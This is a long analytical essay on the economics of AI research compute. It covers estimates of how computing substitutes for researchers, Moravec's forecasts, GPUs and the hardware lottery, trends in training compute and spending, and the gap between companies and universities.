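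In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which a company increases its computing per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing. The two inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At zero, a company needs them in fixed proportions, like trucks and drivers.

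They tried two models. The first counts all the computing used for research. The second counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest AI models, because results from small experiments may not hold at full scale. The second is closer to Moravec's threshold, since extra computing doesn't help if the experiments have to grow just as fast.

| Data or method | Elasticity, all research computing | Elasticity, near-frontier experiments |
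| --- | --- | --- |
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The two models support opposite conclusions. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, which suggests that they were substituting machines for people. But each near-frontier experiment became more expensive, because AI models grew faster than computing prices fell. Companies still spent a growing share on experiments, which suggests that researchers could not replace them. The main estimate of the elasticity in this case is −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

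In the first model, calculating computing prices differently moves the estimate from 2.58 to just below 1, the dividing line between substitutes and complements. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in all their checks, but that is true only of the second model.

The data are also weak. The headcounts include operations staff, many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips each company used. The figures for research computing are the roughest. A news report put OpenAI's spending on it in 2024 at a third of its spending on training, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. The true ratio probably varied, which could distort the results, though a constant ratio other than a third would not. Using a single ratio also keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant in their data, which they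 warn could make the second estimate badly wrong.

Whitfill and Wu later joined a larger group that called these findings inconclusive. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. By that estimate, experiments used nine times as much computing as training, while in Whitfill and Wu's figures they used a third as much as training. The two estimates may use different definitions of training.

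Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing and compare their progress. This would be expensive, so they also suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also calls for randomized computing budgets.

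### How much weight computing has

If the elasticity is close to 1, the Cobb–Douglas function applies and only the weight of computing is unknown. For a company that minimizes its costs, each input's share of the budget equals its weight, so the company's accounts show the weights. Whitfill, answering questions about the estimates online, cites a report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research computing in 2024. That gives computing a share of 59%, not far from the 50% in Moravec's first scenario.

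Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, estimated the weights from research results instead. They measured how much each of 136 image-recognition models improved on earlier ones. They had estimates of the computing used for each model, and used a neural network to rate each research team from its publication record. They estimated that 1% more computing was associated with 0.11 to 0.25% faster progress, and a 1% stronger team with 0.25 to 0.35%. This implies that a laboratory should spend 29 to 44% of its budget on computing, while most other American science and engineering fields spend less than 20% on equipment. Their estimates of the elasticity of substitution cluster tightly around 1.

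These figures suggest strongly diminishing returns within a project. With the two image tasks combined, the weight of computing is about 0.15 to 0.18, so giving a team 199 times as much computing makes its contribution only 2.2 to 2.5 times as large. That would hardly make up for losing 99% of the teams. But both tasks had plenty of labeled images, and the returns to computing may differ where data are scarce.

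In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) gave computing a weight of only 0.20, taken from the payrolls of American research and development organizations. With that weight, computing that doubles every two years doubles output every ten, which is about how fast AI papers and patents grew. The periods of reduced funding known as AI winters, which they date to 1974–1980 and 1987–2000, do not stand out in their data.

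Their study covers the years of the freeze but doesn't test it. They measured the total stock of American computing and assumed that AI received a constant fraction of it, so their estimate of AI's computing power keeps growing even when individual machines get no faster. Their main measures of progress for that period are papers and patents, which can increase without programs getting better. Chess ratings do measure performance, but chess programs ran on faster machines than the rest of the field used.

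| Source of the weight | Weight of computing |
| --- | --- |
| Payrolls of research organizations (Douglas and Verstyuk) | 0.20 |
| Image-recognition research (Besiroglu and colleagues) | 0.29–0.44 |
| Moravec's first scenario | 0.50 |
| OpenAI's reported spending in 2024 (Whitfill) | 0.59 |
| Estimate for AI laboratories (*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*) | About 0.67 |

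Even at the highest of these weights, firing half of Moravec's researchers and spending their salaries on computers would raise output by only about 4%. Firing all but ten would cut output by two thirds. Under this function, Hanson's extreme proposal therefore fails, and a moderate shift from people to machines makes little difference either way. The calculation doesn't apply if progress depends on near-frontier experiments, because researchers without enough computing would then contribute almost nothing. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a reason to take this possibility seriously, since much of the measured efficiency gain may come from a few methods that work better at larger scales.

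Published research gives some evidence on the choice between median and maximum. According to *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), the median paper on large general-purpose AI models used four graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that now do most AI computing, while the average was 46 because a few projects used very many. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined 13,921 papers on language processing and found that those reporting more computing power had somewhat more citations, but that computing power explained little of the variation in citations. Citations measure influence on other researchers, though, and a small project may gain influence by studying a model that someone else trained on thousands of chips.

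### Why nobody bought AI a supercomputer

A reader, David Villa, also asked a question about Moravec's paper. Moravec had written that owners of the largest supercomputers were unlikely to use them for AI, asking why anyone would tie up a $20 million machine to develop one artificial human when millions of inexpensive real ones were available.

Villa offered two reasons. One was to prove that human-level AI was possible, which serious thinkers such as the physicist Roger Penrose doubted. Governments had spent far more to test theories of particle physics. The other was that if $20 million bought something close to human-level intelligence, $30 million or $40 million might buy something beyond it. The resulting machine could then help build better and cheaper ones.

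Moravec replied that the project would cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars, partly because of the expense of running such a computer. His figure of $20 million for 3 million MIPS implies that 100 million MIPS would have cost about $670 million and that Villa's $40 million would have bought only 6 million MIPS.

He thought the main obstacle was that hardly anyone expected AI to produce anything important soon. He compared the field to atomic physics before the Second World War, an oddball interest with little support until the atomic bomb. Before that, chemists got the money, because their gas and explosives had mattered in the previous war. In the 1960s, governments had funded large AI projects in machine translation, the management of nuclear war and, in the Soviet Union, the management of the economy. But computers were then so weak that even this money could not buy enough computing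 power.

Moravec was not campaigning for such a project. Computing power grows in proportion to the money spent on it, but exponentially with time. At one doubling a year, the 33-fold shortfall of a $20 million machine would disappear in about five years. He was happy to keep "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020" rather than ask for a crash program that might bring it a few years sooner. He hoped that household and industrial robots would become a mass market in the following decade and attract far more investment than any government program. Companies eventually spent far more on AI than Villa had suggested, though mostly not on robots.

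## From 2000 to 2026: graphics chips, rising budgets and unequal access

Video games created the mass market for chips that do large amounts of regular arithmetic, which neural networks needed.

### Chips built for games

A graphics processing unit (GPU) draws a scene by doing nearly the same arithmetic for every point on the screen, many times a second. The result for one point rarely depends on another, so the chip can divide the work among hundreds or thousands of small arithmetic units. The computation in a neural network is also mostly multiplications and additions that a computer can do side by side. A student could afford a graphics card, unlike the Connection Machine, which also relied on thousands of simple processors.

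*Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a survey of the field's history, lists nearly a decade of attempts in the 1990s to build fast hardware specifically for neural networks. It attributes the breakthrough of the 2000s to graphics cards, which were cheap because video games were "a huge and competitive market that has driven down hardware prices". By its estimate, the cards could speed up training by a factor of 50 or more.

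An experiment from 2010 shows what this meant in practice. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010) describes plain, large networks trained by ordinary back-propagation on graphics cards. The cards adjusted up to 5 billion connections a second, and each network needed more than 10^15 adjustments:

10^15 adjustments ÷ 5 × 10^9 a second = 200,000 seconds, or 2.3 days

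A standard processor was less than a fortieth as fast and would have taken about three months. Around 1990, LeCun's group had also trained its digit reader for three days. Multiplying its 98,442 connections by the 295,200 image presentations gives about 3 × 10^10 adjustments, so the graphics card made over 30,000 times as many in slightly less time.

The large networks beat every earlier result on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, including those from much more complicated methods. The paper calls back-propagation an "ancient algorithm" and suggests that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms. This is good evidence for Moravec's view, because back-propagation was over twenty years old and had done worse than cleverer methods on slower machines. Karpathy's test of the 1989 network is evidence against it, but he kept the network small, and a small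 network gains little from a faster computer.

The best-known success came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, trained a network called AlexNet on 1.2 million photographs. It won that year's ImageNet object-recognition contest by a wide margin and changed the direction of the field. Training took five to six days on two gaming graphics cards that had sold for about $500 each. Up to this point researchers had gained a great deal of computing power without spending more on each program, just as they had with PCs in the 1990s.

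### The hardware lottery

Neural networks benefited because their arithmetic happened to resemble that of games. Hooker (2020) named this kind of luck in *The Hardware Lottery*. A hardware lottery occurs when a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Hooker argues that such lotteries have delayed progress by making good ideas look like failures.

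Moravec mostly considered how fast a researcher's computer was. Hooker adds that the same computer can be fast for some ideas and slow for others. In 2010, for example, adding a graphics card to a PC could make it 40 times as fast at training neural networks. The same card was almost no use to a researcher writing an expert system in LISP, for the same reason that a Cray would have been little help.

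The argument is hard to test because nobody knows how the losing ideas would have done on hardware that suited them. Neural networks are the best example because they eventually got suitable hardware. Even in their case, slow machines were only part of the reason for the delay. Back-propagation was not widely known until 1986, and large public collections of labeled images came much later.

Hooker's larger worry is that chips designed for one kind of program make it increasingly expensive to try anything else. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies this worry to the Transformer. Hardware makers now optimize for it, so researchers may neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in repeated steps. This could well happen, but fitting the chips cannot be the only reason for the Transformer's success. When Gundlach and colleagues counted arithmetic operations rather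 than hours, the Transformer still needed far fewer than the LSTM.

Researchers can also influence the hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they develop algorithms for new kinds of chips before the chips are widely available, which helps create a market for them. DARPA tried something similar in the 1980s with the Connection Machine, but the market never appeared. The advice is more realistic now that AI companies are among the world's largest buyers of chips.

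### When money per program began to rise

Cheap graphics cards cannot explain how fast training compute grew after 2010. Sevilla and colleagues found that it doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2022, compared with every 21 months before. Growth sped up without a sudden jump, and the result barely changes if the new period begins in 2012. In late 2015, companies began to train some systems with 10 to 100 times as much compute as systems on the trend. The first was AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's DeepMind. Sevilla and colleagues attributed these larger systems to corporate budgets, though they were not confident that the systems form a separate group.

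Other analysts had looked at fewer systems and reached very different results. OpenAI found a doubling time of 3.4 months for 2012 to 2018. A later analysis argued that growth had then stalled, because GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much training compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. Both results depend heavily on a few very large systems.

Doubling every six months means growing fourfold a year. Chips do not improve nearly that fast, so most of the growth had to come from using more of them or using them for longer. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. The performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the length of training runs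 has grown 1.4-fold a year.

The identity for a single machine extends easily to a training run that uses thousands of them:

training compute = performance per dollar × value of the hardware × length of the run

The cost of a run depends on both the value of the hardware it occupies and how long it occupies it. Dividing the growth in cost by the growth in length therefore gives the growth in hardware:

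3.5 ÷ 1.4 = 2.5 times as much hardware, by value, each year

2.5 × 1.4 × 1.49 = 5.2 times as much training compute each year

That is close to the fivefold growth that Epoch AI measured directly. Counted in doublings, the growth divides like this:

| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More money in hardware | 2.5 | 55% |
| Longer runs | 1.4 | 20% |
| Better performance per dollar | 1.49 | 24% |

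About three quarters of the growth comes from spending more on each run. The figures cover slightly different years, but this hardly affects the conclusion. If performance per dollar grew 1.35-fold a year, as an older estimate suggests, better chips account for only 19% of the growth.

Epoch AI estimated that, for the leading models since 2018, chip speed grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the length of training 1.53-fold. By this second calculation, faster chips account for 27% of the growth in training compute, and more chips and longer runs again account for about three quarters.

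Individual chips have also become more expensive. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300, which began shipping in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and has roughly 200 times the performance. By contrast, AI laboratories moved to cheaper machines between 1975 and 1985. The next table compares the three periods on the same scale. The first two rows use McCallum's prices and speeds for single machines, and the last row covers a whole training run.

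| Period | Performance per dollar | Money per machine or run | Computing power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL10 to VAX-11/780, 1975–1985 | +15% a year | −17% a year | −4% a year |
| Dell PCs, 1991–1995 | +93% a year | −3% a year | +88% a year |
| Leading language models since 2020 | +49% a year | +250% a year | +400% a year |

The PCs of the early 1990s improved much faster per dollar than today's AI chips do. The chips' performance per dollar grows 49% a year, doubling every 20 months, which is within the range Moravec gave for computing in general during the freeze. The main difference between the freeze and the present is therefore the amount spent on each program.

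### How long the growth can last

Longer runs are the part of this growth most likely to end soon. The Arizona astronomers' argument for waiting applies to them, and AI companies can wait for better methods as well as better hardware. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that hardware gives 1.35 times as much per dollar. Together, these reduce the cost of the same result by a factor of about 4 a year, and the astronomers' formula gives:

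12 months ÷ ln(3 × 1.35) = 8.6 months

If only hardware improved, the limit would be 40 months, so the estimate depends mostly on the progress of algorithms. Its range is 6 to 14 months. On the current trend, training runs will reach the limit around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stop getting longer and nothing else changes, training compute will grow about 3.7-fold a year instead of 5.2-fold. Companies could make up the difference with more chips, if they can get them.

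That may be difficult. The computing power a leading training run needs while it is running grows about 3.6-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.4), but the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. The largest runs therefore need a growing share of the world's new chips. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing does not go to the leading developers, so this can continue for some years, but not forever.

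### AI becomes the main customer

The money comes mostly from a few very large companies. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, collected their forecasts of capital spending for 2026 from earnings reports and calls:

| Company | Expected capital spending in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | Up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion |
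| Meta | Up to $145 billion |
| SpaceX, which includes xAI | Up to $88 billion |
| Total | Up to $828 billion |

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the first four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, or about $2.3 billion a day. DARPA's Strategic Computing program cost about $1 billion over ten years, or a little under $3 billion in today's money. The comparison exaggerates the difference because some of the companies' spending goes to warehouses, rockets and ordinary computing, but the difference would still be very large without that spending.

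The AI developers' own accounts are more directly comparable with a research budget. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026. These sums pay for serving customers as well as research, and much of the growth would not have happened without paying users.

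This spending has changed the market for graphics chips. In the 2000s, AI researchers used whatever the games market produced, but Nvidia now earns most of its money from AI. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. Data centers brought in $107.6 billion of that, or about 93% (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). Games and everything else Nvidia sells made up the remaining 7%.

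Chip designs have changed accordingly, and AI buyers now pay for the fast connections between processor and memory that McCalpin expected chipmakers to leave out. Fast memory made up 63% of the cost of the components in AI chips in 2026, up from 52% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI's financial data. Google designed its own chips for neural networks, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, with as much combined computing power as 2 million Nvidia H100s, the chip analysts use as a common unit. According to the same research, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the arithmetic speed of its chips grew only 2.6-fold. Agents need fast memory and fast links between chips more than extra arithmetic.

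AI demand also affects what manufacturers plan to build years ahead. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). In the 1970s, by contrast, AI laboratories could not get even one computer built to their own design, as Stanford found with Super Foonly.

When AI researchers bought gaming cards, though, chipmakers' competition for gamers kept the price down. Now that AI is the main customer, its buyers compete with one another, and demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Nvidia keeps about $75 of every $100 in sales after paying for production. From 2023 to the middle of 2024, while companies rushed to buy H100s, performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year. It roughly doubled over the following year as Nvidia's next generation took over. Epoch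 AI estimates that Google's TPU v6e gives about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but the comparison favors Google because it uses what Google pays its manufacturers rather than a market price.

The buyers may not be able to raise their spending much longer. Of the five companies in the table, all but Microsoft spent more on capital in the third quarter than their operations brought in. Unlike in the 1990s, a cut in AI budgets would make training compute grow much more slowly, and would probably slow chip development too.

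### What universities can use

University researchers do not have these budgets. Human Progress quotes a study of more than 500 AI supercomputers in which companies owned about 40% of the computing power in 2019 and 80% in 2025. The study covers perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's capacity, so the exact shares are uncertain, but other estimates also show ownership becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of global AI computing power by the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

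The typical academic project is far smaller. The 2025 study of papers on large general-purpose models found a median of four GPUs. At Epoch AI's 2025 price of $26,000 each, four H100s cost $104,000, almost exactly what Moravec said a VAX cost in the early 1980s. Many projects use cheaper chips, so their hardware costs less.

However, the gap between the computers most researchers use and the most powerful ones has grown much wider. A Cray-1 was 86 times as fast as a VAX at solving linear equations. The largest AI supercomputers contain more than 100,000 chips, 25,000 times as many as the median project used. The largest data center that Epoch AI knows of, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, although no single program has all of it.

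The distance also grows every year. A university group with a level budget gets about 1.49 times as much computing each year for its money, while the leading companies' training runs grow fivefold:

5 ÷ 1.49 = 3.4 times further behind each year

After five years, the group is about 400 times further behind than when it started, because companies spend so much more each year. This is not a second freeze, since the hardware that runs the group's own programs keeps getting better, nor is it dilution in the sense of the 1980s.

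Researchers can still do useful work with four GPUs. In 2024 a group at Brown University surveyed academics about their computing equipment, then tested what similar equipment could do. The group reproduced Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion adjustable numbers, on four GPUs in 18 days. The original training had used 64 GPUs for three days. By using the hardware more efficiently, the group cut the computing time from 192 GPU-days to 72. But a model of that size is very small by current standards, and testing on it would not show the value of a method that works only on much larger models.

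Governments have responded with shared computers. The main American effort is the National AI Research Resource. A task force set up by Congress proposed in January 2023 that the government spend $2.6 billion on it over six years. A year later the National Science Foundation started a pilot, which combines time on government supercomputers with contributions from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. The full $2.6 billion would cover only about 24 days of Anthropic's spending on computing in the third quarter of 2026.

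The pilot gives computing time to hundreds of projects. Researchers share large machines instead of each buying a small one, so it does not exactly repeat the dilution of the 1980s. In terms of the identity, the money per machine is high, but so is the number of programs sharing each machine. A project may be able to use many chips at once, but only until its allocation runs out. The supercomputer centers that the same agency opened in 1985 worked in much the same way.

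Britain has concentrated its hardware more. Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer that opened fully at the University of Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly comparable to an H100. If 100 projects shared it equally, each would have about 54 chips, over ten times the median for published papers. If a single project had the whole machine for a month, and each chip did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, it could perform:

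5,448 chips × 4 × 10^14 operations × 2.6 million seconds = about 5.7 × 10^24 operations

That is about 1% of the 5 × 10^26 operations that xAI used to train Grok 4 in 2025. So even if a national program followed Hanson's 1998 proposal and gave a few researchers much larger machines and the rest nothing, it would not match the companies. It could still allow experiments larger than any university group can run alone. But 99 other projects would get no computing time that month, and a public agency would find it hard to defend that choice to their researchers.

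### Two of Moravec's forecasts

In his exchange with Hanson, Moravec suggested that "Microsoft or someone else" might decide to greatly increase the computing power available to its researchers. He thought this would speed up their work somewhat, though by less than the increase in power. Such an increase came about 17 years later with Google's AlphaGo, the first of the unusually large systems in Sevilla and colleagues' data. Microsoft is now one of the world's largest buyers of AI hardware.

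It is unclear whether Moravec was right about the second part, because nobody has measured how much faster research goes with more computing, and existing estimates of how well machines can replace researchers contradict one another. Companies' spending is easier to compare with his model, which splits the budget equally between people and machines. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, found that hardware made up 47 to 67% of the cost of developing several leading models, and research staff 29 to 49%. His guess was therefore close for the first generation of large language models. The balance has probably moved toward machines since then, given how quickly spending on computing has grown. The distinction between people and machines is also becoming less clear, because OpenAI's researchers have been doubling their use of AI coding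 agents about every month, and an agent that writes and runs its own experiments does part of a researcher's job.

Moravec's other, more precise forecast, from his 1998 paper, was that machines costing about $1,000 would reach 100 million MIPS, his estimate of the human brain's computing power, in the 2020s. He set the price low because he thought machines with human abilities would make economic sense only when they cost less than people. American consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so $1,000 then is about $2,000 today.

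Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999. It can perform up to about 105 trillion floating-point operations a second. If one operation counts as one instruction, that is 105 million MIPS, and Moravec's forecast came true almost exactly and several years early.

But an operation is not an instruction, and the result depends heavily on how one converts between them:

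| Way of counting | Rating of the card |
| --- | --- |
| One operation counts as one instruction | 105 million MIPS |
| A combined multiplication and addition counts as one instruction, not two | 52 million MIPS |
| An instruction that 32 arithmetic units carry out together counts once | 1.6 million MIPS |
| Speed relative to a VAX on linear equations | 750 million MIPS |

The last row divides the card's 105 trillion operations per second by a VAX's measured 140,000. It is probably too generous, because the card's figure is a theoretical maximum. The third row is too strict, because one instruction on a graphics card does far more work than one on a VAX. According to Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), such ratings also usually assume 32-bit numbers, while modern AI programs mostly use shorter ones, which the chips process faster. Moravec based his scale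 on detecting edges in images, which graphics cards do very well. The first two rows are therefore the fairest, and by either he was right to within a factor of two.

He was right partly for reasons he did not give. At the yearly doubling he described for the late 1990s, computers would have gone from 500 MIPS in 1998 to 100 million MIPS in about 2016. Doubling actually took about 18 months over the period to 2025, and the ordinary processor in a home computer is still far short of the target. The forecast succeeded because he had allowed several extra years and because games created a mass market for a different kind of chip.

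Memory has fallen much further behind. Moravec estimated that the brain's synapses store the equivalent of 100 million megabytes, which fitted his rule of one megabyte per MIPS. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes (about 32,000 megabytes) of its own memory, around 1/3,000 of Moravec's estimate. A language model's adjustable numbers have to fit in this memory for it to run quickly, and the largest models do not fit. Smaller models have improved quickly enough to compensate in part. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models running on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from less than a year earlier.

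Moravec also thought that the supercomputers used to train robot programs might be 1,000 times as powerful as the computers inside the robots. Today's largest data center is closer to a million times as powerful as a home computer. Even at its full rated speed, an RTX 5090 graphics card would take about 150,000 years to repeat the training of Grok 4.
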